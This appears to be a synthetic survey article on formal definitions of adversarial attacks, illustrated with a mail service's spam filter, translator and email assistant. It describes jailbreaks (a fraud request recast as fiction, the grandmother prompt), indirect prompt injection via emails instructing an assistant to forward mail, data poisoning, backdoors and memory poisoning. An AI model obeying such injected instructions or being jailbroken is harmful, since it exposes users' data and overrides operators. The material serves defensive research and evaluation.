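# Formal definitions of adversarial attacks across classifiers, generative models and instruction-following models

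## Three kinds of model and the attacks made on them

An adversarial attack on an AI system is a deliberate attempt to make it produce an output it should not. The attacker usually changes the input, for instance by altering a few pixels in a photograph or hiding a sentence in a web page, but sometimes changes the training data instead. Early research dealt mostly with image classifiers (Li and Fung, *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, 2025), whose failures are easy to describe, such as labelling a photograph of a cat "dog". Researchers now also use the term for attacks on systems that write text, translate it, or send email on someone's behalf, where it is much less obvious what counts as a failure. A formal definition is meant to be precise enough that two observers of the same event will agree on whether an attack took place and whether it worked.

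### What the models take in and put out

A mail service, for example, can contain all three kinds of model. Its spam filter sorts incoming messages. Its translator turns messages in other languages into the reader's own. Its email assistant carries out requests, such as summarizing the morning's mail, and can send replies.

The spam filter is a classifier, a model that assigns each input one of a fixed set of labels, here "spam" and "legitimate". For most messages the right label is obvious, though people may disagree about some newsletters.

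The translator is a generative model, which produces open-ended output such as text or images. Models that generate text usually build it piece by piece, a process Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. Software splits the input into tokens (words, parts of words or punctuation marks). The model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the process repeats with that token added to the text. The selection rule often involves chance, so the translator can produce different translations of the same message, and more than one may be fine. This lack of a single right output distinguishes the translator from the filter more than the machinery does. Villa and colleagues treat a classifier as very close to a language model, with a much smaller set of possible outputs.

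The email assistant is an instruction-following model, which is a generative model trained to carry out requests in its input. Millière (2025) describes this training in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment*. After its first training, a language model only continues text. When given a factual question, OpenAI's original GPT-3 often repeated it or produced variations on it. Developers therefore train the model further on requests paired with good responses, and then on human preferences. In this last stage, raters compare several answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and the first model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. This makes the model much more likely to decline harmful requests.

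The assistant also receives more input than the other two models do. *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) divides the assistant's input into a system prompt, which holds the application operator's standing instructions; a user message; and data, such as documents, web pages or received emails. The model should follow the instructions in the system prompt and the user message, and treat the data purely as material to work on. But all three share one context, and any token in it can in principle influence what the model does next.

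### What an attack looks like on each

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, usually slightly, so that a model errs on it. For instance, a spammer may respell a few words or swap in synonyms so that a message the spam filter would have caught reaches the inbox, still readable. In the classic version, for images, the change is too small for a person to see. Millière points out that this isn't possible for text, because words are discrete and anyone can notice a changed letter. "Slightly" must therefore mean something else for text, perhaps that a human reader still takes the same message from it.

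The translator can fail in the same way. If someone replaces one ordinary word in a contract notice with a rare synonym, the translation might make the wrong party liable for the payment. Li and Fung report that synonyms and small misspellings can cause errors in the text a language model generates as well as in its classifications.

The assistant is open to two further attacks. The first is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to produce what its safety training was meant to make it refuse. For example, a user asks the assistant for a fraudulent message from a bank, and it refuses. The user then recasts the request as a scene in a novel, and the assistant writes the message. Only a model that refuses requests can be jailbroken, so the term doesn't apply to a spam filter.

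In a prompt injection, attacker text overrides the instructions of the application or user that the model is serving. For example, a stranger sends the user an email containing a line that tells the assistant to forward the user's correspondence to an outside address. When the user asks for a summary of the inbox, the assistant forwards the correspondence. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He et al., 2026) uses a very similar case, in which an agent summarising customer emails encounters one that demands all the customer data. Forwarding mail is harmless when the user requests it, so whether it is part of an attack depends on who gave the order and whether the action serves the user's task.

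The email from a stranger is an indirect injection, because the attacker plants text in material that the model reads. In a direct injection, the attacker writes the user's message. Both occur in practice. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*, reported in October that the security company Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to manipulate both human readers and AI assistants. Damianakis and Psounis cite EchoLeak, an exploit that extracted data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the victim clicking anything.

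### What the attacker can see, and when the attack happens

These descriptions leave open how strong the attacker is. A threat model specifies this by stating the attacker's goal, knowledge, powers and limits. For example, a threat model might assume that the spammer wants to get advertisements into inboxes, knows roughly how spam filters work, and can write any message but cannot access the mail service's computers. Changing one of these assumptions may greatly change how secure the filter appears.

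An attacker's options depend heavily on how much they know about the model. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's internals. A spammer who has a copy of the filter, for example, can compute how much each small change to a message would lower its spam score and choose the changes that lower it most. With black-box access, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs. The spammer might open an account with the service, send it test messages, and see which ones land in the spam folder. Villa and colleagues give the Llama and DeepSeek families, whose internals anyone can download, as typical white-box targets, and Anthropic's Claude as a black-box one. However, a prompt developed on an open model may also work on a closed one with a similar architecture.

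The attacks on the mail service so far all happen at inference, when the trained model is in use and the attacker chooses its input. A training-time attack corrupts the learning itself. If the spam filter learns from users who click "not spam", a spammer can open many accounts and click "not spam" on their own advertisements. Researchers call this data poisoning. A backdoor is a stealthier form of it, in which the model behaves normally until a chosen trigger, such as a rare phrase, appears in the input. Li and Fung cite BackdoorLLM, a benchmark on which backdoors remained effective with only 15 to 100 poisoned samples.

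Villa and colleagues classify training-time attacks as persistent, because they change the model, and jailbreaks and prompt injections as transient, because their effect ends with the session. This distinction roughly holds for a model on its own, but not for an assistant with a memory. Siu and colleagues describe attackers who plant text in an agent's stored notes, where it affects later sessions even though the model is unchanged.

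### Two terms without agreed meanings

The plain meanings of "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" given above are among several in use. Willison (2024), a programmer who blogs about language models, complained that people wrote "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking. Some writers still do this. Millière uses "prompt injection" for prompts that get round a model's safety training, and says that the successful ones jailbreak the model, so the two terms name an attempt and its success. Lin, Mu and colleagues (2024) open their survey, *Against The Achilles' Heel*, by treating "prompt attacks" and "LLM jailbreak" as names for one phenomenon, but define jailbreak and prompt injection separately in the next section. Li and Fung define the two as a single class of attacks whose members often overlap.

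Researchers use the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreak" differently. One well-known prompt asks a chatbot to play the user's late grandmother and puts a dangerous request in a bedtime story. Millière lists it among prompt injections. Damianakis and Psounis say it is a jailbreak when sent to a model with no system prompt, and cannot be an injection because there is no instruction for it to override.

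Papers differ on how to classify a message in which a customer tells a company's chatbot to disregard its instructions and explain the firm's confidential pricing. Siu and colleagues treat this as a textbook direct injection. *Attack Atlas* (Rawat, Schoepf and colleagues, 2024) gives attacks that tell a model to ignore its instructions as an example of attempts to jailbreak, although its own definition of direct injection would fit the customer's message just as well. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) would count the message as both, because it treats injection and jailbreaking as successive steps of one attack. Injection gets the attacker's text in front of the model, and jailbreaking then gets the model to do what its training or its system prompt forbids.

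The broadest definition of prompt injection does not require an attacker. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, an article on the August 2026 risk list from the security foundation OWASP, defines prompt injection as any input, including a legitimate user's, that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend. Under this definition, a user of the email assistant can inject a prompt by accident.

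These differences in terminology affect what researchers count. Damianakis and Psounis surveyed more than twenty public datasets of prompt injections and found no standardized set of attack categories in any of them. They left benchmarks of harmful requests with no instructions to override out of their own merged collection, but a researcher using Millière's terms would have had good reason to keep them. Siu and colleagues note that an agent that withstands jailbreaks may still fall to direct injection, so a buyer who reads "resistant to prompt injection" in a product description needs to know which attack the vendor tested.

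Damianakis and Psounis offer the most workable distinction between jailbreaks and injections. They define a jailbreak by its goal, defeating the model's safety training, and an injection by its mechanism, overriding somebody's instructions. One attack can therefore be both, such as an email containing instructions for the assistant to write something it was trained to refuse.

### What any definition has to fix

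Better labels can only partly resolve these disputes, because each one depends on something the label doesn't specify. Any definition of an attack has to specify the system, the failure, the attacker and the scoring rule.

The dispute over the grandmother prompt is about which system is under attack, since whether the prompt overrides anything depends on whether there is a system prompt. Naming "the model" as the target is therefore too vague. For the email assistant, the definition must cover the model, its system prompt, the mail it reads and the actions it can take.

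People disagree about whether the pricing question caused a failure, because the chatbot broke its operator's rule but no safety rule. A definition has to specify which rules count. According to Rawat and colleagues, an attack on a classifier leads to a well-defined outcome, such as a wrong label, but the undesired outcome for a generative system depends on context and partly on opinion. They give the example of a question about building a bomb, which may be malicious when put to a general chatbot but relevant to the work of a defence organisation.

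The OWASP case raises the question of whether there has to be an attacker and, if so, what that person knows and can change. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) observes that the attacker in the usual jailbreak is the user. In an indirect injection, the user is often the victim. A definition that refers only to "malicious input" does not distinguish these situations.

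The labels do not specify the scoring rule. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attacks that a human or software judge counts as successful. Lin and colleagues found that studies differ mainly in the judge. Some count an attack as failed if the response contains a stock phrase such as "I am sorry", while others use a second language model as the judge. Rawat and colleagues explain that the phrase check can record a failed attack when a model apologises but still supplies the harmful content, and a successful one when the model gives an irrelevant response without apologising.

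A scoring rule also needs a baseline. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) gives the system a plain hazardous request, then an adversarially transformed version of it, and measures whether safety gets worse. Without the first step, a system that answers every harmful request would appear very easy to jailbreak, even though it complies without any attack.

The rule also has to state the number of tries because, as Villa and colleagues remark, an attacker needs only one success. An attack that works only 2% of the time has about a 64% chance of working at least once in fifty independent tries, and a spammer can send fifty emails for almost nothing.

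## Describing the system and the behaviour that counts as failure

Researchers must describe a system and what counts as failure before they can say what an attacker may change or whether an attack worked. Villa and colleagues offer a notation for both that fits spam filters as well as email assistants. They take their method from cryptography, where researchers describe a system as a set of algorithms, state what those algorithms should do without interference, and then examine what an adversary can make them do.

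### A common form for learned systems

They call any such system an AIOracle. Its LEARN phase produces a model from data, and its INFER phase uses the model to produce a result. Language models, chatbots, classifiers and agents all fit this description. An agent's result is code that some environment then runs.

In Villa and colleagues' framework, the data come from a set called source, which stands for everything there is to know. Source is an idealization that nobody can write down, so an algorithm called GENERATE_DATA extracts a part of it, the corpus, and formats it for training. GENERATE_DATA has to be a program that someone could write.

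Training usually happens in stages, so Definition 1 in the paper splits learning into r rounds. Each round i has its own pair of algorithms, GENERATE_DATAᵢ and LEARNᵢ. Adding the single INFER makes an AIOracle a set of 2r + 1 algorithms. The model starts out empty, and each round updates it in two steps:

corpusᵢ ← GENERATE_DATAᵢ(source)

model ← LEARNᵢ(model, corpusᵢ)

A language model that goes through pre-training, fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on ranked answers has r = 3 rounds, and therefore seven algorithms. Dividing training into rounds makes it possible to specify which stage an attacker tampered with, and so to distinguish planting web pages that end up in the pre-training data from bribing the people who rank the answers.

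After training, the system works by computing

result ← INFER(prompt, context, model)

The prompt is what the user supplies, either free text or a fixed string that stands for an action such as pressing a button. The context is what the application supplies to support the task: the system prompt, stored documents and tool output. The result is a sequence of tokens, which may include calls to external tools. One call to INFER covers the whole token-by-token process, including its randomness, so the same prompt and context can give different results.

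### The mail service in this form

The assistant reads a system prompt s, a user message u and data d. In the notation above, u is the prompt, while s and d belong to the context. The three parts of the mail service then look like this:

| | Spam filter | Translator | Email assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rounds | Labelled messages, then one more round for each update from "not spam" clicks | General text, then messages paired with translations | General text, then requests paired with responses, then ranked answers |
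| Prompt | The incoming message | A fixed string meaning "translate this" | The user message u |
| Context | Empty | The foreign-language message | The system prompt s and the data d |
| Result | "Spam" or "legitimate" | Text in the reader's language | A reply, tool calls, or both |
| Acceptable if | The label is right | The meaning survives | The result does what the user asked, within the rules and without harm |

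Some of these entries are choices. For example, the translator's message could just as well go in the prompt. Putting it in the context records that one person pressed the button and another wrote the message, which will matter when a threat model specifies who can write what.

An assistant may also need several calls to INFER for one request. Villa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a summary of their unread emails. In the first call, the prompt is that request, the context is empty, and the result is a short program. The program fetches the unread emails, pastes them after an instruction to summarize what follows, and calls the same model again with this text as the prompt and the user's request as the context. The second call returns the summary. Both results must be acceptable. The program must do what the user requested, and the model must not treat text in the emails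 as an instruction when it writes the summary.

This example doesn't quite match the paper's definitions, because the emails arrive in the prompt, while the definitions list tool output under context. Whether third-party text appears in the user's input matters a great deal for prompt injection. Representing the input as a triple (s, u, d) avoids the problem by keeping the three parts separate.

### The acceptance predicate

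The notation so far describes only what a system does. To specify what it should do, Villa and colleagues use a predicate φ, which takes a prompt, a context and a result, and returns 1 if the result is acceptable and 0 if it is a failure. For the spam filter, φ returns 1 if the filter labels a letter from the reader's bank "legitimate" and 0 if it gives that label to an advertisement for fake watches. Each application has its own φ, but Source is the same for all of them.

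They also state that φ is "not implementable", meaning that no program can compute it. An acceptable result has to be correct, useful and harmless, and they argue that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. For example, if a user asks about their next meeting and the system answers that it is the one after the current meeting, the answer is correct but useless, and it takes a user to recognise that.

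Another, more general reason is that if a program could compute φ, its owner could attach it to the model's output and block every bad result. Villa and colleagues, discussing work by Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), point out that a computable test for harm would already be a filter. Likewise, a program that computed φ for a spam filter would itself be a perfect spam filter, and the mail service would use it to replace the old one.

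So classifiers and chatbots differ mainly in how far people can compute φ, rather than in whether a program can. Readers can label ten thousand messages as spam or legitimate and mostly agree, and a tester can check the filter against those labels, but nobody can list the acceptable answers to everything a user might ask an assistant.

Judging a finished result may still be easier than producing one. For each φ, Villa and colleagues define a companion φ′ for the judging task:

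φ(prompt, context, result) = 1 exactly when φ′((prompt, result), context, "accept") = 1

A system built for φ′ reads the request and a proposed result, and answers "accept" or "reject". It is also an AIOracle and makes mistakes, so it can only approximate φ. The paper also raises the possibility that a good judge has to be about as complex as the system it judges.

φ can be a conjunction of simpler rules, in which case a result has to pass all of them. The main split is φ = φ₁ ∧ φ₂, where φ₁ requires the result to be helpful and φ₂ requires it to be harmless. Helpfulness splits again into correctness and usefulness. A developer can add a clause for confidentiality, so that an accurate summary fails if it reveals someone else's mail. With φ split up, a tester can report which clause an attack broke. The clauses do overlap, though. Villa and colleagues count a wrong sum as a harm, because a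 student might believe it, and so one arithmetical error breaks both φ₁ and φ₂.

Helpfulness and harmlessness can also conflict. When a user asks the assistant for a fraudulent message that appears to come from a bank, writing it is harmful and refusing doesn't help the user. If φ₁ required the assistant to satisfy every user, no result for this request would pass φ. Villa and colleagues avoid this by measuring both clauses against the objectives of the design, so a refusal can be acceptable even if the user is unhappy with it. This keeps φ consistent but gives whoever sets those objectives a great deal of control over what counts as failure.

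### Failures that depend on the input and failures that don't

φ has three arguments, but a particular φ need not use all of them. For an image classifier, the input is essential. The label "dog" is a failure on a picture of a cat and correct on a picture of a dog, so somebody who swaps the cat picture for a dog picture and gets the label "dog" has attacked nothing. With harmful text, the input seems not to matter. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw this contrast between adversarial images and jailbreaks, on the grounds that a model should never generate harmful text at all.

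Failure is input-independent if φ(prompt, context, result) = g(result) for some rule g that depends only on the result. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) uses a rule of this kind. A system fails whenever its output is in D*, the set of all unsafe outputs, regardless of the prompt.

The difference affects how much freedom an attacker can have. If failure depends on the input, a definition must limit how far the attacker may alter it. Otherwise, swapping the cat for a dog would count as a successful attack. Rando and colleagues see no equally meaningful limit for jailbreaks, where any input that produces the forbidden text succeeds.

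Harm is probably never fully independent of the input, however. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that in the most general sense it may depend on the prompt, but set this aside for simplicity. If someone uses the translator to read a threatening letter in a language they don't know, a faithful translation is also threatening. A rule based only on the result would count it as a failure, even though the reader badly needs the translation. In a related example from Rando and colleagues, an attacker asks a model to repeat a harmful passage that the attacker has typed in. Under a rule g(result), the attack counts as a success because the output is harmful, even though it reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

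Prompt injection is usually like misclassifying a cat as a dog, in that the output alone doesn't show whether the system failed. A model's command to forward the user's messages looks the same whether or not the user asked for it.

### Why "harmful" is hard to define

Rando and colleagues argue that the shift from classifiers to language models has left researchers without a clearly defined goal. An attack on an image classifier succeeds if it keeps the change to the image within a stated limit, such as 8/255 per pixel, and the classifier gives the wrong label. A jailbreak succeeds if the output is "harmful" or otherwise "undesirable", but neither word has a formal definition. Language models produce free-form text for an open-ended range of purposes, so testers have no single task on which to measure an error rate.

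In practice, researchers use phrase checks or model judges. Rando and colleagues object that using a model judge is circular, since it moves the vague task of defining harm to another language model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), an audit of such judges, found that they agreed with human labels only slightly more often than chance. Human labels can be unreliable too, because people without the relevant expertise can't tell whether instructions for a bomb would produce a working one.

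A classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give that label to a cat, whereas a chatbot only has to avoid certain outputs, such as instructions for explosives, in every situation. Rando and colleagues consider whether this makes jailbreaks the easier problem, and object that the same knowledge can take many forms. A user can also split a harmful request into several innocent-looking questions. This exposes a limit of φ, which checks one call to INFER at a time. Five answers may each pass and together give the full instructions. To catch this, a tester would have to treat the whole conversation as the result.

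A clear definition does not make a system secure either. Kim and colleagues separate defining unsafe output from enforcing the definition. A developer has only an approximation D̂ of the true set D*, so an attacker can aim for outputs in D* but not in D̂. To study enforcement alone, they chose a definition with no such gap, under which an output is unsafe if and only if it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital letter. Their best fine-tuned models avoided the word on every ordinary test question, but at most 3.5% of the time after the attackers appended an optimized string of tokens to the questions. Filtering the output worked, as it should when a program can compute φ.

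The argument from vagueness therefore applies more strongly to measurement than to definition. A definition of an attack can take φ as given and be exact about everything else, as Villa and colleagues' definition does. Two testers who accept that definition may still disagree about whether a particular jailbreak worked, because they disagree about φ. This is less of a problem for prompt injection. As Rando and colleagues point out, the attacker's goal there is often an action such as sending an unauthorized email, and a tester can check whether the email was sent.

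### Objectives that a tester can check

Rando and colleagues think demonstrations on vague problems are worthwhile when the potential harm is clear and immediate, but that scientific work should focus on formal, well-defined sub-problems. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) independently reached a similar diagnosis in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* and worked out the remedy in more detail.

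They start from a definition of robustness that has no φ in it. Let f be the model, x an input, C(x) the set of altered inputs the attacker may use, and d a distance between outputs. The quantity of interest is the largest change in output that the attacker can cause:

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x̃)), taken over all x̃ in C(x)

For a classifier, d is 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they match. For a language model, f(x) is a probability distribution over possible responses, and the standard distances don't capture meaning. For example, "send it" and "don't send it" have opposite meanings but are only one word apart.

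Even where d is easy to choose, δ* and φ measure different things. A model that gives dangerous instructions however the request is worded can have a δ* of zero while failing φ every time. Conversely, if the spam filter mislabels a message but labels it correctly after the sender changes a word, δ* is 1 even though the change did no damage.

Schwinn and colleagues argue that current benchmarks mix up these two properties, which they call robustness and alignment. Some benchmarks count reproducing copyrighted text as a security failure. But some developers never trained their models to avoid this, and those models may copy text verbatim for ordinary users. A low score may then reflect a design choice and be weak evidence of how well the model resists attack.

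As a remedy, they suggest studying narrow objectives one at a time, for example with a dataset of explicit instructions to use slurs, since detecting a slur is much easier than judging harm. They add that this would spare researchers from reading a wide range of toxic material and remove disagreements that come from cultural background. The last claim seems too strong, because somebody still has to decide which words count as slurs.

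Another suggestion is to train a model to withhold a secret key unless its input contains a hidden trigger. The attacker's goal is to obtain the key. Success is easy to check. The experimenters also know in advance that a successful input exists, which they would not know for an ordinary safety-trained model.

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, built a test of this general kind. They took mathematics and biology questions with known answers and made models refuse them, either with a system prompt or by fine-tuning the models on refusals. They also reworded mathematics questions to be about bombs, which triggered the models' existing safety training. Because odd wording might itself cause mistakes, they wrote another version about things like unicorns and kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in that version.

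They then applied jailbreaks and measured two things. The success rate is the share of questions on which the model gives an answer instead of refusing. The utility is the share of those answers that are correct. Comparing this with the original model's accuracy gives what they call the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

If a model gets 90% of the questions right before a jailbreak, and 45% of its answers after the jailbreak are right, the tax is 0.5. In terms of φ, the model fails if it answers a forbidden question. Whether the answer is useful to the attacker is measured separately, by checking it against the answer key, so nobody has to judge harm.

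Forbidden sums are very different from fraud or explosives, so results on them may not carry over, a concern Schwinn and colleagues take seriously. Image classifiers that did well against small pixel changes sometimes failed when an attacker merely changed the colours. Rephrasing a harmful request in the past tense was enough to jailbreak most leading language models, a weakness that automatic attacks had not revealed. Deployed systems also surround the model with filters and monitoring, which a simplified test leaves out. Schwinn and colleagues therefore present narrow objectives as a complement to realistic testing, which seems right. A test with forbidden sums can show that one attack method beats another at getting past refusals, but it gives only weak evidence about how often the email assistant would write a fraudulent letter.

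### Objectives of a deployed system

A company that runs an email assistant needs a φ for its own product. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) proposes deriving it from the system's purpose. Penetration testing means hiring people to attack a system to find its weaknesses. Traditionally, the testers succeed by gaining access to something, such as a server or a password. Under the paper's broader definition, an attacker penetrates an AI system by inducing behaviour that violates an operational objective, which is an outcome or constraint that the system should preserve even under attack. The attack must also be feasible under an explicit threat model.

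The main example is an assistant that helps a security team sort alerts. An attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant later retrieves, and the assistant downgrades a serious incident, so no human analyst sees it. The system has failed at its job even though the attacker stole no password and broke into no server.

Allahbakhsh and colleagues insist that testers write down specific objectives before testing. "The system should be safe" is too vague. A usable objective for the alert assistant is that it must never close a serious incident without an analyst's confirmation. A comparable one for the email assistant is that no message leaves the account unless the user has confirmed it. A program can check this from the logs, so at least this clause of φ is computable. A rule that the user must have *wanted* the message sent would be closer to what people care about, but much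 harder to check.

The definition also excludes ordinary mistakes. If the assistant reports a meeting that isn't in the calendar, that is a model failure, and it counts as a penetration only if an attacker induced it and it violates an objective. Allahbakhsh and colleagues use a separate category, behavioural susceptibility, for cases in which an attacker influences the system's behaviour without violating an objective.

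That category shows why the boundary of the system matters. Suppose a stranger's email leads the assistant to issue a command to forward the inbox, and the mail server blocks the command because the user hasn't confirmed it. φ is 0 if the system is the model alone, but 1 if the system includes the server, because the objective has then held. Both descriptions are legitimate, but a report is of little use unless it states which one it uses.

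Some operational objectives don't fit φ as Villa and colleagues define it. Allahbakhsh and colleagues allow objectives with thresholds, such as keeping accuracy above a certain level under attack. For the spam filter, an operator might require that at most one legitimate message in a thousand goes to the spam folder. No single result can violate that requirement, so the tester has to either apply φ to each message and set the threshold on the total, or define a predicate over a batch of results.

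### Whose objectives?

All of this assumes that somebody has decided the objectives. Villa and colleagues observe that, without regulatory oversight, the developer or provider of a model has unique authority over what counts as true and ethical. If the designers train a model to state that elephants can fly, that output meets the design objectives, and φ accepts it. They recognize that users, application developers and regulators may want different things and that φ may reflect this tension, but their formalism takes φ as given. Operational objectives have the same difficulty, since the organization that deploys a system may have purposes its users don't share.

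Suppose a user asks the email assistant how to cancel their subscription to the mail service. The operator's system prompt tells the assistant to steer such users towards a discount and not to explain how to cancel. The developer of the underlying model forbids the assistant to deceive users. A reply that falsely claims cancellation is impossible may suit the operator, but it breaks the developer's rule and fails the user. A polite refusal to discuss cancellation satisfies the operator and the developer but leaves the user without an answer.

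One way to handle this is to write a predicate for each party and require a result to pass all of them. No result can pass here, because the user wants the explanation that the operator forbids. The assistant then fails on every such request even with no attacker present, so φ can't be used to distinguish attacks from ordinary use. Ranking the parties avoids this. If the developer's rules override the operator's, and the operator's override the user's, the polite refusal passes. But the choice of ranking is contestable, and users may reasonably object to being ranked last.

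A tester can also keep the predicates separate, as φ_dev, φ_op and φ_user, and report a result for each, which makes clear who the attacker is. If a customer talks a company's chatbot into explaining its confidential pricing, the response is a failure under φ_op but a good answer under φ_user. If an operator instructs the email assistant to slip advertisements into people's outgoing mail, the result is a failure under φ_user but not under φ_op, and the operator is the adversary.

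## Stating what the attacker knows and may change

The acceptance predicate φ defines which results are failures. The threat model must state what an attacker can do to cause one: what the attacker sees, which text they write, how far that text may depart from an ordinary message, and how many attempts and how much computing power they have.

### Four labels for the attacker's powers

The AIOracle framework lists the attacker's powers in a set called ATK, which can contain up to four labels. Each label has a counterpart in the mail service.

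| Label | What the attacker can do | Case in the mail service |
|---|---|---|
| `see_model` | Read the model that training produced | A spammer has a copy of the filter |
| `black_box` | Run the model on chosen inputs and read the results | A spammer opens an account and sends it test messages |
| `inject_learn` | Change the training data | A spammer clicks "not spam" on their own advertisements |
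| `inject_infer` | Choose the context that the model reads when in use | A stranger sends an email that the assistant will summarize |

Spam groups have marked large amounts of spam as "not spam" to mislead Google's classifier, according to Securelist, a site run by the security company Kaspersky.

The labels `see_model` and `inject_learn` also include a training round number. White-box access means seeing the model after the last round. If the mail service built its assistant by fine-tuning a model that anyone can download, an attacker may have seen the model after an early round but not after the last.

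ATK can also be empty, because the attacker always chooses the prompt. This assumption suits the spam filter, whose prompt is the incoming message. A spammer who respells a few words without knowing whether it will work needs no labels. The assumption fits indirect prompt injection poorly, because the victim writes the user message u and the stranger writes only one email in the data d. Under `inject_infer`, the attacker chooses the prompt and the whole context, including the system prompt s. An assistant that withstands this attacker should also withstand the stranger, but an attack that needs all these powers may be impossible for a stranger. A threat model for the email assistant therefore needs more detail than the labels provide.

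### What the attacker sees

"White-box" and "black-box" are also coarse terms. In *SoK: Analyzing Adversarial Examples*, a study of attacks on image classifiers, Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) divided an attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and the defence. They ordered the items within each category. Roughly, one item ranks above another if an attacker can efficiently compute the second from the first.

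For example, an attacker who sees a spam filter's score for every label knows more than one who sees only the winning label, because the winning label is the one with the highest score. An attacker who has the model's parameters knows more still, because they can compute the scores. But some kinds of knowledge can't be ranked this way. If one attacker has the filter's training messages and another sees its scores, neither can work out what the other knows, so neither is simply the stronger attacker.

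This ordering can be used to check experiments, because an attacker who knows more can ignore the extra knowledge and so should never do worse. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) uses the term "hardness inversion" for results that break this rule, such as a defence that appears to hold up better against white-box attacks than black-box ones. In such a case, the white-box attack was probably a poor one.

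Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared published results from 20 papers, selected from 83 recent ones. On undefended classifiers of ImageNet photographs, an attack that used only the model's output labels succeeded over 99% of the time, and the white-box attacks at least 95%. In a transfer attack, the attacker builds a substitute model, finds inputs that fool it, and uses them on the real target. More surprisingly, the best of these attacks reached 93%. These comparisons are rough because the papers attacked different models and allowed different amounts of change.

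However, transfer attackers often knew a good deal about the target. Fenaux and Kerschbaum found that most of them used the target's own training procedure to build the substitute, and that the papers assumed this without saying so. One attack without the target's training data or similar data succeeded only 47% of the time on a different set of images, although the target was an unusual model. So the term "black-box" covers attackers whose knowledge ranges from almost nothing about a model to nearly enough to rebuild it.

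Recent work on language models is more explicit. *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) allows its black-box attackers to use substitute models. It rules out fine-tuning, pre-filling (writing the beginning of the model's answer), and access to the training data.

Knowledge of the defence matters too, although none of the 83 papers on image classifiers used such knowledge. Papers on agents now tend to assume that attackers know a lot about the defence. In *MemLineage* (2026), which proposes a defence for agents' memories, the attacker knows everything about it. In *Trident* (2026), a design for protecting agents from indirect injection, the attacker knows how the defence works but can't see what the models read. They see only effects in the outside world, such as an email arriving at an address they control.

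This is a better description than `black_box` of the stranger who writes to the email assistant, because the stranger never sees the summary that the assistant gives its user. But the stranger could open an account with the same mail service and practise there.

### Which text the attacker writes

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a comparison of jailbreaks and defences, lets the attacker write only the user message u. Some published jailbreaks also require changing the system prompt, which an ordinary chatbot user can't do, so comparing them with the rest would be unfair. *Trident* instead trusts the user and lets the attacker write the contents of emails, web pages and files, but not change the system prompt, the tools or the model's weights. A defence could do well under one of these threat models and fail under the other.

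For an agent, "the data d" covers many sources with different authors. *Taming OpenClaw* (2026), a security analysis of an autonomous agent, describes an attacker who plants outside content, one who distributes tampered plugins, and a customer of a shared system who tries to reach other customers' data. In the mail service, the first might send an email, the second might publish a calendar plugin, and the third might rent an account.

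*Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026), a benchmark for agents on supercomputers, similarly distinguishes among people who can influence a results file, a job's log or the output of a tool. It also explains why testers should state what access the attacker starts with. An attack that requires unauthorized administrator access demonstrates an ordinary break-in and reveals little about the agent. Likewise, an attacker who has stolen the user's password doesn't need to inject a prompt.

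It is easy to misjudge which sources an attacker can write to. *Trident* lets a policy declare a source trusted if no attacker can write to it, and assumes that such declarations are correct. A policy might declare the user's own calendar trusted, but any stranger can write to it if it accepts invitations automatically.

Attackers can also influence a source indirectly. *MemLineage* describes an agent that reads a hostile web page, writes a summary shaped by the attacker's text, and saves it in its memory. If the email assistant keeps notes on its user's contacts, a stranger's email could cause it to note that the stranger's requests need no confirmation. A threat model that lists only the text attackers type themselves would omit this indirect influence.

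### How far the attacker may alter the input

For classifiers, researchers long concentrated on how much an attacker may change an input. Gilmer and colleagues set out five possible rules in 2018, from strict to loose:

- **Indistinguishable perturbation.** The attacker receives an example at random and may make only changes that a person can't detect.
- **Content-preserving perturbation.** The attacker again receives the example, but the changes may be obvious as long as the content survives. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture to evade a copyright detector, because their viewers don't mind.
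- **Non-suspicious input.** The attacker may create any input that looks real to a person.
- **Content-constrained input.** The attacker may create anything that carries a certain content. Spam belongs here, since a spammer can write any message at all if it delivers the advertisement.
- **Unconstrained input.** Anything goes, as when a thief tries to unlock a stolen phone that recognizes its owner's face.

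Well over fifty papers on defences had adopted a rule close to the first one, using a mathematical limit on the size of the change as a proxy for what people can see. Gilmer and colleagues complained that these papers studied toy games. They looked for a real system in which attackers would have to make undetectable changes, but found no compelling example.

A common motivating example was a stop sign altered so subtly that a self-driving car misreads it but people don't notice the change. But an attacker who wants to cause a crash could put a bag over the sign or knock it down without knowing any machine learning.

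The mathematical limit also represents human perception poorly. Shifting a whole picture by one pixel is hard to notice but usually counts as a large change. Gilmer and colleagues tried two crude attacks on what was then the best defence for classifying handwritten digits. Changing only the unimportant background pixels defeated it every time. Drawing a line across the image at random took a median of six attempts to defeat it. The digit was still readable in both cases.

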